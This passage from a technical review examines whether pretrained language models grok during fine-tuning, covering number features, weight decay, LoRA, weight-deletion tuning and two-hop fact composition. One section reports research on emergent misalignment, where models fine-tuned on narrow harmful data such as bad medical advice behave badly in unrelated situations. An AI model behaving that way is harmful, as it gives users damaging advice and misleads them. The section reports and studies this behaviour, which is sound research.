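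Zhou and colleagues then removed either the long or the short waves from the outputs of the attention layers, the feed-forward layers between them, or both kinds of layer. With nothing removed, accuracy was 99.7%.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the low-frequency components from the feed-forward layers caused errors such as 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit correct. Removing the high-frequency components from the attention layers caused errors smaller than 6. The model therefore gets the size of the answer mainly from the low-frequency components in the feed-forward layers, and the last digit mainly from the high-frequency components in the attention layers.

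The GPT-2-XL trained from scratch had no short waves. All its test answers were within 2 of the correct sum, so it had learned the approximate size of the answer but did not always get the exact digit. The pretrained model's token embeddings already contain the short waves.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested these embeddings without the other pretrained weights. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95% when trained from scratch. With the pretrained token embeddings frozen and all other weights randomly initialized, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds and learned much faster, so the embeddings alone accounted for the improvement.

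This is good evidence that pretrained features can determine whether a network finds the exact rule, but it doesn't show that they removed a grokking delay. The study compares final accuracy and speed of convergence, not the times at which training and test accuracy passed a threshold. Errors of at most 2 also don't look like those of a network that has only memorized its training data. And the training set covered about 80% of the possible pairs, a share at which networks learning addition modulo 113 show no delay even when trained from scratch.

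### How number features arise in pretraining

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied the origin of these waves and found that a strong wave is not always a usable feature. They trained several kinds of model, most with about 300 million parameters, on roughly 10 billion tokens of web text. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every model's number embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the text.

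To test whether a model could use the waves, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy 100, a transformer's embeddings scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, had stronger waves at period 10 but scored no better than guessing. A strong wave guarantees only that the average vector for numbers ending in 7 differs from the average for numbers ending in 8, and the individual vectors may be so scattered that the groups overlap.

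Fu and colleagues include the earlier GPT-2 study among the studies that inferred too much from the waves. The criticism barely weakens that study's main result, because GPT-2-XL's embeddings scored 99.4 on Fu and colleagues' own last-digit test, and the removal experiments had shown that the model depends on the waves.

They also changed the pretraining text to see where the usable feature comes from. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping each number as common as before, the waves remained but the probe's score fell to chance. Moving sequences of numbers into unrelated documents lowered the score from 85 to 29. The model therefore learns the feature largely from the words and other numbers around each number. Both the waves and the probe's accuracy grew smoothly during pretraining, so a model can acquire a feature that helps with addition without a sudden transition.

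They then fine-tuned two of these models on addition with six and nine digits. The model pretrained on normal text learned much faster than the one pretrained on text with random numbers. This is close to a controlled test of the argument in fine-tuning, since the models differed only in the numbers they had read. But random numbers remove everything a model could learn about numbers from context, including their size, so we can't attribute the result to the last digit alone. The comparison also doesn't include when either model had memorized its training examples, so it only shows a difference in the speed of learning in general.

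Without pretraining, whether a model grokked could depend on its random seed. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on about 500,000 sums in which every number was a single token. One run with the AdamW optimizer grokked, but another that differed only in its seed neither fully fitted its training data nor generalized.

### Supplying the features directly

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, did measure the delay. They trained a feed-forward network on addition modulo 113 with a quarter of the possible pairs, and changed only how the numbers were represented at the input:

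- With a separate symbol for each number, the network grokked.
- With vectors from a general-purpose text-embedding model made by OpenAI, it also grokked.
- With binary digits, test accuracy improved gradually.
- With sines and cosines at a few preset speeds, the network memorized and generalized at the same time.

The second result shows that pretraining does not always remove the delay. The text-embedding model had learned from a great deal of language, but its vectors probably had the wrong features. Nearly all the language models that Fu and colleagues probed represent a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 very clearly, but most do not represent its remainder after division by 7. Features suited to decimal numbers are of little use for arithmetic modulo 113.

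The representation also mattered more than the size of the initial weights. Xu and colleagues tuned that size carefully and still saw grokking. A standard measure of how far a network has moved out of lazy training changed similarly with all four representations, so the move from lazy to rich training can't fully explain the difference in delay.

GrokTransfer obtains suitable features without anyone knowing them in advance. It first trains a small, weak network on the task until it partly generalizes. The target network then starts with the embedding E = AB, where A is the weak network's embedding table and B is a random matrix that converts it to the target network's width. Both A and B can change during training.

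They prove that this works for an artificial task in which each input is a list of numbers, 80,000 in their experiment. The label is the product of the first two numbers, which are each 1 or −1. The rest are noise, each 0.05 or −0.05. Each noise value is small, but together they form a vector about ten times as long as the signal. The noise differs from one example to the next, so a network can memorize the 400 training examples by their noise. A network with 2,048 hidden units did so by epoch 5 but began to generalize only around epoch 80.

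The argument has three steps:

1. The weak network has three hidden units. It can't exceed 75% accuracy, because the signal has four possible sign combinations and a correct solution needs a unit for each. In practice it reaches about 75% and learns three of the four.
2. These units give very little weight to the noise, so using them as an embedding reduces 80,000 numbers to three informative ones. Suppose the units respond to (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). An input with signal (−1, −1) becomes roughly (0, 0, 2), and one with signal (1, 1), the combination the weak network never learned, becomes (0, 0, −2). The missing combination is therefore still easy to recognize.
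3. A wide network that receives these three numbers needs only one step of gradient descent. With high probability, it then classifies every training example correctly and makes almost no errors on new ones.

The second step of the proof assumes that the weak network's weights on the noise are small, which Xu and colleagues found in experiments. The proof covers only this simple task, but it explains how a network stuck at 75% accuracy can supply what a larger one needs to reach nearly 100%.

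The method also worked on addition modulo 113 with an eight-layer transformer as the target and a small feed-forward network as the weak network. The transformer used the weak network's embedding, taken when that network had reached 30% test accuracy, and generalized with little delay. Training both networks took about a fifth of the time needed to train the transformer from scratch.

However, the weak network must have begun to grok first. In a separate test with embeddings from different stages of its training, those from before that point did not allow the target to generalize well with little delay. GrokTransfer therefore still requires the slow search for features, but moves it into a network that takes little compute to train. Pretraining may do something similar on a much larger scale, although number features grow smoothly, which shows that the earlier stage need not include a delay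 of its own.

### Features that get in the way

A feature that speeds up one task can block another. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 until the models grokked one operation. The researchers then moved either the embedding or the middle of the network (everything between the embedding and the output layer) into a new network, froze it, and trained the rest on a different operation.

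The table gives the smallest share of all possible examples that was enough for the new network to generalize within 300,000 steps. The researchers tested shares from 30% to 90%.

| New operation | From scratch | Embedding from addition | Embedding from multiplication | Middle from multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | never | 30% |
| 2a − 3b | 40% | 30% | never | 30% |
| ab + b | 50% | never | 40% | 30% |
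| a² − b² | 30% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| (a + b)³ | 30% | 30% | never | never |

The embedding from addition also prevented a network from learning plain multiplication, which networks otherwise grok easily from 30% of the examples. The two operations need different features. After a network learns addition, its embedding contains a few strong frequencies, whereas after it learns multiplication, the embedding contains all the frequencies at about the same strength. 2a + b can use much the same frequencies as addition because doubling a number only doubles its angle on the clock.

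Furuta and colleagues do not work out the algorithm for multiplication, but number theory makes this pattern unsurprising. Every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Multiplication is therefore addition on a different clock, with 96 marks and the numbers in the order 1, 5, 25, 28, 43 and so on, starting at mark 0. For example, 5 is at mark 1 and 25 is at mark 2, so their product is at mark 3, which is 28 (5 × 25 = 125, or 28 modulo 97). A simple wave on this clock looks jagged when the numbers are put back in their usual order, and describing it then takes all the ordinary frequencies.

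Unsuitable features can be worse than none, probably because they lose information that a simple layer might need, while random vectors keep it. When Furuta and colleagues froze an embedding of random vectors, the network still grokked addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each of the 97 numbers had a vector of 128 entries, so the next layer could form any wave it needed as a weighted sum of those entries. An embedding trained on addition keeps mainly a few waves, and no weighted sum of those produces the others. The network would have to rebuild the missing waves in its later layers, and it failed to do so in the runs with this embedding.

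The middle layers sometimes transferred better than the embedding. Networks learning addition could use middle layers trained on multiplication, and vice versa, which fits the idea that networks solve both tasks by adding positions on a clock. But middle layers from a network that had learned subtraction did not help a new network learn even subtraction when it had to relearn everything around them.

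Fine-tuning is usually less restrictive than this. Full fine-tuning can change features that don't suit the task, and LoRA can add to the frozen matrices it targets. A language model's embeddings also encode much more than a single operation. The more realistic risk is that pretrained features make a workable but inexact solution easy to learn, and that the model then takes longer to replace it. These experiments don't test that possibility, but they do make it unwise to assume that pretraining can only shorten the delay.

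### A delay is not needed for the circuit

Delayed generalization might be preferable if having features in place from the start led to a worse solution. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily. They kept the data, architecture and regularization the same and changed only the size of the initial weights. They counted a run as grokking if the delay was longer than the time the network took to fit its training data.

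One task was addition modulo 113, where the typical hidden unit in both groups responded mainly to the sine and cosine of a single frequency. The other task, from physics, was to classify a 16 × 16 grid of cells, each pointing up or down, as ordered or disordered. The units in both groups tracked the pattern's energy, which is higher when more neighbouring cells disagree. Nanda and colleagues had already found the same trigonometric circuit in networks that learned modular addition without a delay, and the physics task extends the finding beyond arithmetic.

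The networks did differ in how compactly they stored the features. Manning-Coe and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero and measured the remaining accuracy. On modular addition, some of the steadily trained networks tolerated far more deletion than the grokked ones. With ten times the usual weight decay, deleting 95% of their weights lowered accuracy by only 5%, though the clean wave pattern was breaking down by then. The advantage disappeared with larger training batches and never appeared in the physics task, so it isn't a general benefit of steady learning. But the experiments give no sign that grokking produces better features or a more compact network. It remains unknown whether networks can learn some tasks only through grokking.

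The physics task also suggests that not every delay is time spent finding features. In modular addition, the waves became clearer throughout the delay, but in the physics task, the units' correlation with energy hardly changed until test accuracy rose. Until then, the weights moved almost straight towards zero, as they would under weight decay alone. This delay looks more like the norm-driven one in *Omnigrok*, and these results give no reason to think that partly formed features would shorten it.

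### How little post-training may need to change

In the experiments above, researchers knew which features the task required. For most fine-tuning tasks nobody does, but it is possible to ask how much of the pretrained model has to change. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, restricted the change severely. Their method, Deletion Tuning, freezes every pretrained weight and learns only which ones to set to zero. It chooses them from a single matrix in each layer, the gate projection, which controls how much of the signal passes through the feed-forward part. (In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert has its own.)

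In the main reinforcement learning runs, which rewarded correct answers to maths problems, the method deleted fewer than 0.05% of all weights.

| Model and test | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Deletion Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, GSM8K | 1.2% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion, GSM8K | 60.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen, 3 billion, six maths tests | 37.7% | 44.4% | 42.0% |
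| Qwen, 7 billion, six maths tests | 40.2% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Qwen, 30 billion, six maths tests | 49.4% | 58.4% | 58.5% |

Deletion Tuning also matched full fine-tuning on the largest models tested, which had 3 billion parameters in supervised fine-tuning and 7 billion in distillation, where a model learns from a teacher's predictions. It fell short with several of the smaller models. The gains depended on training, since a standard pruning rule that picks weights to delete without learning from the task left accuracy within 2.4 points of the starting level.

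Deletion Tuning never writes a new nonzero value into the model, so the tuned model must solve the problems using pretrained weights. This fits the idea that large models already contain most of what such tasks need. Results from repeated sampling also support this idea. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 53% of the GSM8K problems on a single attempt but 95% within 128 attempts. After Deletion Tuning, the figures were 82% and nearly 100%. Most of the gain came from the model reliably solving problems it could already solve occasionally, although it also solved some that it had missed in all 128 attempts before training.

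The result doesn't prove that the model already had a complete generalizing circuit for these problems. Lu and colleagues compared the overall geometry of the weight changes, not the circuits that produce the answers, and removing a connection can change a computation as well as expose an existing one. The small number of deletions doesn't rule out memorization either. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the compressed list of deletions takes up 8.4 megabytes, or about 67 million bits. Its training set had roughly 7,400 problems, so the list has room for around 9,000 bits per problem, far more than it takes to store a final answer.

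The experiments also did not test for a delay. They compared the best held-out scores, but did not record when the model had fitted its training problems or continue training long past that point. A model might need to change very few weights and still take a long time to find the right ones.

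## Whether weight decay can cause grokking in a fine-tuning run

Weight decay can cause grokking only if it substantially shrinks the weights of a network that has already memorized its training data. It easily does this in networks trained from scratch, but it hardly changes the weights with the settings people normally use to fine-tune a language model.

By itself, weight decay multiplies every weight by about e^(−ηλt) after t steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Realistic values for full fine-tuning are a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.01. At these values, each step removes one ten-millionth of a weight, so 10,000 steps shrink the weights by 0.1%, and halving them would take about 7 million steps. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, as in many grokking experiments, the weights halve in about 700 steps. These figures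 are calculated from the formula and leave out the effect of the gradient.

Fine-tuning usually changes the pretrained weights only a little, and weight decay shrinks that change by the same fraction as the rest of the weights. A small amount of shrinkage therefore leaves most of the memorized answers' contribution to the weights in place. For example, if the weights shrink by 0.1%, 99.9% of that contribution remains.

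The gradient also has a much larger effect per step than decay. AdamW rescales gradients so that one step can move a weight by roughly η, whereas decay moves it by ηλ times the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02 and a weight decay of 0.01, the decay step is about 5,000 times smaller. The effect of decay can still add up, because decay always pulls in the same direction while gradient steps partly cancel out, but this takes a substantial fraction of the decay timescale, which here is 10 million steps.

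Storing the weights only in bfloat16, as some fine-tuning runs do, can remove even this small effect. This 16-bit format has between two and three significant decimal digits, so with ordinary rounding, a change of less than about 0.2% rounds back to the old value. Reducing a weight by a ten-millionth then does nothing, however often the optimizer repeats it. Runs that keep a 32-bit copy of the weights avoid this problem.

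### Decay timescales in published runs

Most runs lower the learning rate during training, so the number of decay timescales is the weight decay multiplied by the sum of the learning rates over all steps. A linear or cosine schedule that ends at zero gives about half as many timescales as a constant rate equal to the schedule's peak.

Two fine-tuning studies can be compared with the from-scratch experiments because they gave pretrained models tasks where one might look for delayed generalization. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models fictional facts and tested whether they could combine them. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on small sets of long worked solutions, repeated up to 256 times. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*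 (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) gives full pretraining settings for several models.

The last column of the table is a calculation from the studies' settings and allows for falling learning rates.

| Run | Peak learning rate | Weight decay | Steps | Decay timescales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, addition (Truong and colleagues) | 0.001 | 1 | 2,100, generalized | 2.1 |
| From scratch, addition (Truong and colleagues) | 0.001 | 0.1 | 12,700, generalized | 1.3 |
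| From scratch, addition (Truong and colleagues) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 15,000, did not generalize | 0.15 |
| From scratch, two-hop facts (Wang and colleagues) | 0.0001 | 0.1 | about 700,000, generalized | 7 |
| From scratch, Wikipedia facts (Abramov and colleagues) | 0.00005 | 1 | up to about 300,000 | up to 7.5 |
| Pretraining, 4 billion parameters (Han and colleagues) | 0.00015 | 0.1 | about 38,000 | 0.3 |
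| Fine-tuning, worked solutions (Kopiczko and colleagues) | 0.00002 | 0 | up to 51,200 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, fictional facts (Balesni and colleagues) | 0.00001 | 0 | about 4,300 | 0 |

The figure for Abramov and colleagues assumes that their training software's default schedule lowered the learning rate linearly to zero. At a constant learning rate, the run would have lasted 15 timescales.

Neither fine-tuning study used weight decay, so weight decay can't explain their results. The models could still have grokked for another reason, since small networks can grok without weight decay.

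A typical weight decay would have made little difference. The longest runs of Kopiczko and colleagues would have needed a weight decay of about 2 to last one decay timescale, and the run of Balesni and colleagues in the last row about 47. Han and colleagues also fine-tuned their models, in one case for three epochs on 395,000 maths examples, or about 18,500 steps. With their peak learning rate of 0.00001 and a cosine schedule, even a weight decay of 1 would shrink the weights by only about 9%.

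Some measurements from small networks suggest that weak decay may be a bigger obstacle to grokking in large models. In *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026), researchers trained networks of three sizes for up to 15,000 epochs with a weight decay of 0.01. Ten of 12 runs grokked at the smallest size (12,000 parameters), eight at the middle size and one at the largest (50 million parameters). The researchers' explanation is that networks relax slowly towards the generalizing solution when decay is weak, so training probably ended before most of the larger networks could reach it. This interpretation relies on a theory for linear or nearly linear models.

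### What decay does in full fine-tuning and in LoRA

Suppose that someone fine-tunes all the weights with decay strong enough to matter. Call the pretrained weights W and the change that fine-tuning makes to them D. The squared norm of the result is

‖W + D‖² = ‖W‖² + 2W·D + ‖D‖².

Suppose the pretrained weights W have a norm of 100 and the fine-tuning change D has a norm of 1. If D is at right angles to W, it adds 1 to a squared norm of 10,000, and doubling its size would add 4 instead. If D points directly against W, it lowers the squared norm by 199. Weight decay in full fine-tuning therefore pushes mostly towards undoing the pretrained weights. A small change has almost no advantage over a somewhat larger one, so the norm account gives little reason to expect a change that memorizes the training data to give way to one with a smaller norm.

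Weight decay can also damage pretrained abilities that the fine-tuning task doesn't use. While a model trains on arithmetic, the gradient restores the weights that arithmetic uses, but it doesn't restore weights that matter only for French grammar, for example. The ungrokking that Varma and colleagues observed is a severe version of this problem.

In LoRA, weight decay acts only on the added product BA, so strong enough decay brings back the pretrained model. *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (2026) uses this limit of infinite regularization as its baseline without fine-tuning. Decay in LoRA therefore penalizes the norm of the change, which raises the question of whether a general solution needs a smaller change than a memorized one. Creating the same pressure in full fine-tuning would require penalizing distance from the pretrained weights instead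 of distance from zero.

Two details follow from the product form:

- Decay shrinks both B and A, so their product shrinks at twice the rate. After one timescale, each factor is at 37% of its original size and the product at 14%.
- Penalizing the squared norms of two factors amounts to penalizing the sum of the singular values of their product. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions.) Han and colleagues discuss this result for the matrices in attention, but the mathematics is the same for BA. Changes that use only a few directions are therefore cheaper. AdamW applies decay separately from the gradient, so the equivalence is only approximate there.

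LoRA runs also tend to use higher learning rates than full fine-tuning. At a constant learning rate of 0.0002 and a weight decay of 0.01, 10,000 steps shrink the product by only 4%. With a weight decay of 1, the same run lasts two decay timescales, about as long as the addition runs that grokked, and decay alone would leave only 2% of the original product. This is the most practical setting for testing whether weight decay can cause grokking in a pretrained model, though decay that strong might prevent the model from memorizing its data.

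*LoRA-Leak* (2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama-2 on three datasets, with no weight decay and with ordinary values from 0.0001 to 0.1. It then ran membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given text was in the training data and so give a rough indication of memorization. Weight decay had no significant effect on the model's performance. The best attack score changed by less than 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The experiment was about privacy, not delayed generalization, but it gives no sign that weight decay in this range removes memorized training data.

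### Weight decay during pretraining

Weight decay may matter more during pretraining than during fine-tuning. Han and colleagues pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters at different weight decay values, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. On the reasoning tasks, the models that did best after fine-tuning had been pretrained with a weight decay of 1 or, in the longest pretraining run, 0.3, both higher than the usual 0.1.

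The shorter pretraining runs of the Llama-type models lasted only 0.1 to 0.3 decay timescales with a weight decay of 0.1, but 1.3 to 3.1 with a weight decay of 1, as calculated from their settings. The stronger decay therefore had time to reshape the weights during pretraining, whereas decay does not have enough time to do so in ordinary fine-tuning.

The benefit was not always visible in the base model. In the longest run, on 210 billion tokens, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the validation loss slightly, from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model did better after fine-tuning. Too much decay harmed the base model, whose average score on five general benchmarks fell from 61% to 56% at a weight decay of 1.

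Models pretrained with more weight decay overfitted their training text less, and simple classifiers could extract information from their internal vectors more easily. Fine-tuning might find a rule sooner if useful features are easier to reach. Han and colleagues stress that these explanations are correlational, and they compared final scores after three epochs, so their results don't show whether weight decay during pretraining changes a grokking delay.

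Weight decay can also produce a late gain when there are no memorized answers to remove. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares pretraining runs of a 135-million-parameter model with a weight decay of 0.1 and with none. When the learning rate fell over the last 30% of training, the run with decay overtook the other and finished with a lower loss. When it fell over only the last 10%, the run with decay did not catch up before training ended. This happens because decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps each step large relative to them. The model learns more early on, but the benefit shows only once the learning rate falls. A late gain that depends on weight decay therefore does not by itself establish grokking.

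### Whether a general solution costs less than a narrow one

The norm account also requires the general solution to fit the training data with a smaller norm. The most relevant evidence from fine-tuned language models concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, also behaves badly in unrelated situations. Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigated the cause in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025). They had to add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere to get one that gave bad advice only on medical questions. Compared with this narrow solution, the general solution reached a lower training loss for a given norm, and its loss rose less when the solution was perturbed.

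Varma and colleagues proposed this kind of difference in efficiency for small networks, but the result here shows a preference rather than a delay. Grokking requires a model to learn the less efficient solution first and abandon it later, whereas here the researchers deliberately produced the narrow solution with an extra penalty. The narrow solution also covers medical questions outside the training data, so it is a rule rather than a set of memorized answers. Comparing it with the broad rule therefore doesn't establish that either is more efficient than memorization.

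The change that produces general behavior can be very simple. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced general misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model by adding LoRA adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible, to nine layers. This is consistent with weight decay penalizing the general solution only lightly, but a low-rank change can still have a large norm.

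Changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't seem to make the narrow solution easier to find. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports tests of 29 schedules on one model and one dataset. None improved behaviour outside the training domain while keeping the training loss similar or lower.

### Gwern's proposal

A much more ambitious idea is to choose training settings that force a transition to a general solution. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, proposes training extremely oversized networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with very high learning rates and strong regularization. The high learning rate would "catapult" the network into a distant region of weight space where solutions generalize much better. Gwern suggests testing this on models with several trillion parameters, using relatively few training steps and a learning rate that repeatedly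 rises and falls. Gwern calls the proposal speculative and rates its chance of being right as "unlikely".

One part of this idea has a little support. The results in *Small Enough to Know Everything* are consistent with larger networks tolerating stronger weight decay, although the study tested only three values and could not locate the best one. However, Truong and colleagues found that too much decay prevented grokking in their small transformer, and Song and Ye's formulas predict that grokking disappears again in sufficiently large networks. An experiment on emergent misalignment tested 29 schedules, including cyclical ones. The cyclical schedules did not bring the improvement Gwern hopes for, but the experiment used an ordinary model and a different measure of generalization.

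Gwern also expects such a network to perform poorly until late in training and to memorize little of its data. A late jump in performance would not be grokking, because training accuracy would not have saturated first.

The proposal is about training new models, and applying it to full fine-tuning would defeat the purpose of starting from a pretrained one. With the settings of the addition experiments, decay alone would shrink the pretrained weights nearly to zero within a few thousand steps. The gradient would preserve some of what the fine-tuning data require, but the model would have to relearn much of the rest from a small dataset.

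## Two-hop reasoning in fine-tuned pretrained models

Small transformers trained from scratch can learn to combine two stored facts by grokking. Language models need the same ability, so this task is a natural place to look for grokking in a pretrained model. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on it, and none learned to combine two new facts without writing out the intermediate step. This result doesn't rule out grokking in fine-tuning, because the experiment lacked several of the conditions under which small transformers grok.

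### Fictional married couples

The training data described 693 invented triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. A model that has learned "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" should be able to say in which city Russ's spouse was born. (Every name is a single token, which explains the odd choice of words.)

The models trained on both facts of every triplet. For 450 triplets, they also trained on the two-hop question, once with only the answer and once with written reasoning that names the intermediate entity (such as Hay) before the city. The two-hop questions about the other 243 triplets were the test set. With 30 wordings of each question, the training set had 68,580 examples.

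After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They did well on the test questions when they could write out the reasoning, but no better than chance when they had to answer directly. For Llama and Qwen, Balesni and colleagues compared the loss on the correct city with the loss on a random city from the other test answers. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so the models had not started to favour the correct answer. This doesn't exclude hidden progress, since in modular addition the test loss stayed high while the generalizing circuit formed.

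One possible cause was that the model had stored the facts in the wrong order. A model that finds the spouse in layer 20 can no longer use a birth city stored in layer 10. Balesni and colleagues trained only the lower layers of Llama on the marriages and only the middle layers on the birth cities, then all layers on the two-hop questions, and repeated the sequence. The test loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Storage order could hardly have been the whole explanation, because if the facts were scattered at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy should have been around 50%.

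The researchers also added a loss term that rewarded the model for representing the spouse in layer 10, at the end of the phrase that describes the spouse. One version trained the vector there to predict the spouse's name through the output layer, and another trained it to resemble the name's input embedding. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for the test questions, and its direct answers did not improve.

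### Where composition worked

Llama's accuracy rose above chance when both facts about a couple always appeared in the same training document, but it fell back when facts about ten other couples separated the two facts. This setting is a weaker test of two-hop reasoning because a document that mentions both Russ and Showing lets the model link them directly, without going through Hay.

Without fine-tuning, Llama could also combine facts given in the prompt. Even this is hard for many models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that 8-billion-parameter models pretrained on a trillion tokens recalled single facts from a prompt almost perfectly but could barely combine two of them without writing out their reasoning.

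The most informative success came from combining a new fact with one learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues made 17 datasets of about 20 facts each, which linked fictional people to real things, such as a favourite programming language. They then asked two-hop questions, such as who created that person's favourite language. Llama recalled over 99% of the new facts and correctly answered about 65% of direct questions about the real things and roughly 20% of the two-hop questions, well above chance. Since the people were fictional, Llama could not have memorized the two-hop answers in pretraining.

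These runs trained on about 20 facts for 20 epochs in batches of four, or only about 100 steps, so there was no long delay before the model generalized. The model must therefore have had most of the machinery for two-hop reasoning before fine-tuning started.

### Why the failure says little about grokking

The two-hop ratio, the number of training compositions per atomic fact used in them, was very low at 0.5 (450 compositions built from 900 facts). The network that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch generalized at a ratio of 7.2.

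| | Fictional couples | Symbolic facts (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Pretrained | Random |
| Atomic facts used in training compositions | 900 | 38,000 |
| Training compositions | 450 | 273,600 |
| Two-hop ratio | 0.5 | 7.2 |
| Training steps | About 4,300 | About 700,000 to generalize |
| Do the test facts appear in other training compositions? | No | Yes, in the test the network passed |

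Generalizing saves little storage on the couples data, if we count the facts each circuit has to store, as Wang and colleagues did. A memorizing circuit stores 1,386 atomic facts and 450 compositions, or 1,836 items. The generalizing circuit found in small transformers stores second-hop facts twice, so it also needs 1,386 + 450 = 1,836 items to cover the training compositions. A more efficient circuit could store the birth cities only in the upper layers, which would save about a quarter. With 7.2 compositions per atomic fact, generalizing saves about three quarters.

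Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio may have been too low to push the models to learn two-hop reasoning. They add that it is unclear whether the ratio in pretraining text is high enough. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that the ratio in natural text is often too low.

A higher ratio might not have been enough, because the test questions were out of distribution in both hops. No fact about the 243 test couples appeared in a two-hop training example. Zhang and colleagues found that standard transformers trained from scratch also fail this kind of test, even after millions of steps. The late rise in accuracy occurs on in-distribution questions, which the fictional couples don't allow because each fact belongs to exactly one chain. A pretrained model could therefore have grokked in the same way as the small transformers and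 still failed on all 243 test couples.

Training was also short. The two open models went through the data once, which contained each fact in 30 wordings, and their learning rate fell to zero by the end. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models took about 50 times as many steps to generalize as to memorize. A pretrained model may memorize faster, but it would have to finish within about 90 steps for a delay of that relative length to fit in a 4,300-step run.

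The reported accuracies cover single facts and unseen two-hop questions. They do not show whether the models had memorized the 450 training compositions, which is needed to identify a grokking delay. The experiment showed no delayed generalization, but it did not recreate the conditions for it. It does show that ordinary fine-tuning on isolated facts, with a few examples of how to combine them, is not enough to make a model combine other new facts.

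### Facts that a model can state but not use

Balesni and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning gives the bridge entity the wrong internal form for the second hop. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce a vector that makes it output "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from the vector it computes on reading "Hay". Written reasoning solves the problem because the model writes "Hay" as text and can then read it.

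Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested a version of this idea on edited facts. For example, models learned that a person was now a citizen of Japan, then had to name the head of state of that person's country. After 40 epochs of LoRA fine-tuning, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered about 30% of such questions correctly, compared with 51–54% for the original facts. Shi then replaced the middle-layer vector for the bridge entity with the one the model computes when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. On a fill-in-the-blank form of the questions, this raised the fine-tuned Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to 54–55%. Inserting the vector for a different entity gave at most 20%. The second lookup therefore still worked, but it had been receiving the wrong input.

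A training method based on this finding adds a loss term that pulls the vector for a phrase like "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" towards the vector the model computes when given "Japan". Shi applied it to an extended version of the task with fictional people and real things. Llama's accuracy rose from 17% with plain fine-tuning to 49%, without any two-hop training examples. Its knowledge of the real things limited the achievable accuracy to 67%. Grokking is not needed in this case because the method directly gives the model a usable bridge entity. The result does not extend to the fictional couples, where the second fact is also new.

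Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring a grokking delay in this area, in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They taught pretrained models biomedical and academic facts, training on each fact in a separate 30-epoch run, and recorded when the model could reliably recall the fact and when it could reliably use it. The models learned to recall facts within a few epochs. They often took much longer to answer questions that chained two facts, and they never learned to answer many of these. At the end of training, six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters recalled at least 97% of the facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18% of the chained questions.

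To see what changed in between, Dai and colleagues tested every pair of layers after each epoch. They copied the vectors for the first entity in the question from one layer to the other and checked whether the answer became correct. Just after memorization, copying the vector from a layer that held the fact to one that could use it often produced the correct answer. In successful runs, this worked for more and more pairs of layers, until the model answered correctly without any copying. In failed runs, this spread stopped early. At the end of training, copying between the best layers raised accuracy on chained questions to between 18 and 54%. These figures are upper bounds because they depend on knowing which layers to choose.

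This delay passes some of the four tests for grokking. The model had memorized its data, could not yet answer the held-out question, and later could. But a single question is either right or wrong, so its accuracy has to jump. The average delay also excludes the cases that never succeeded. The models were trained on single facts, with no two-hop examples from which to learn a rule. The delay was probably the time it took for one fact to spread to layers where an existing circuit could use it.

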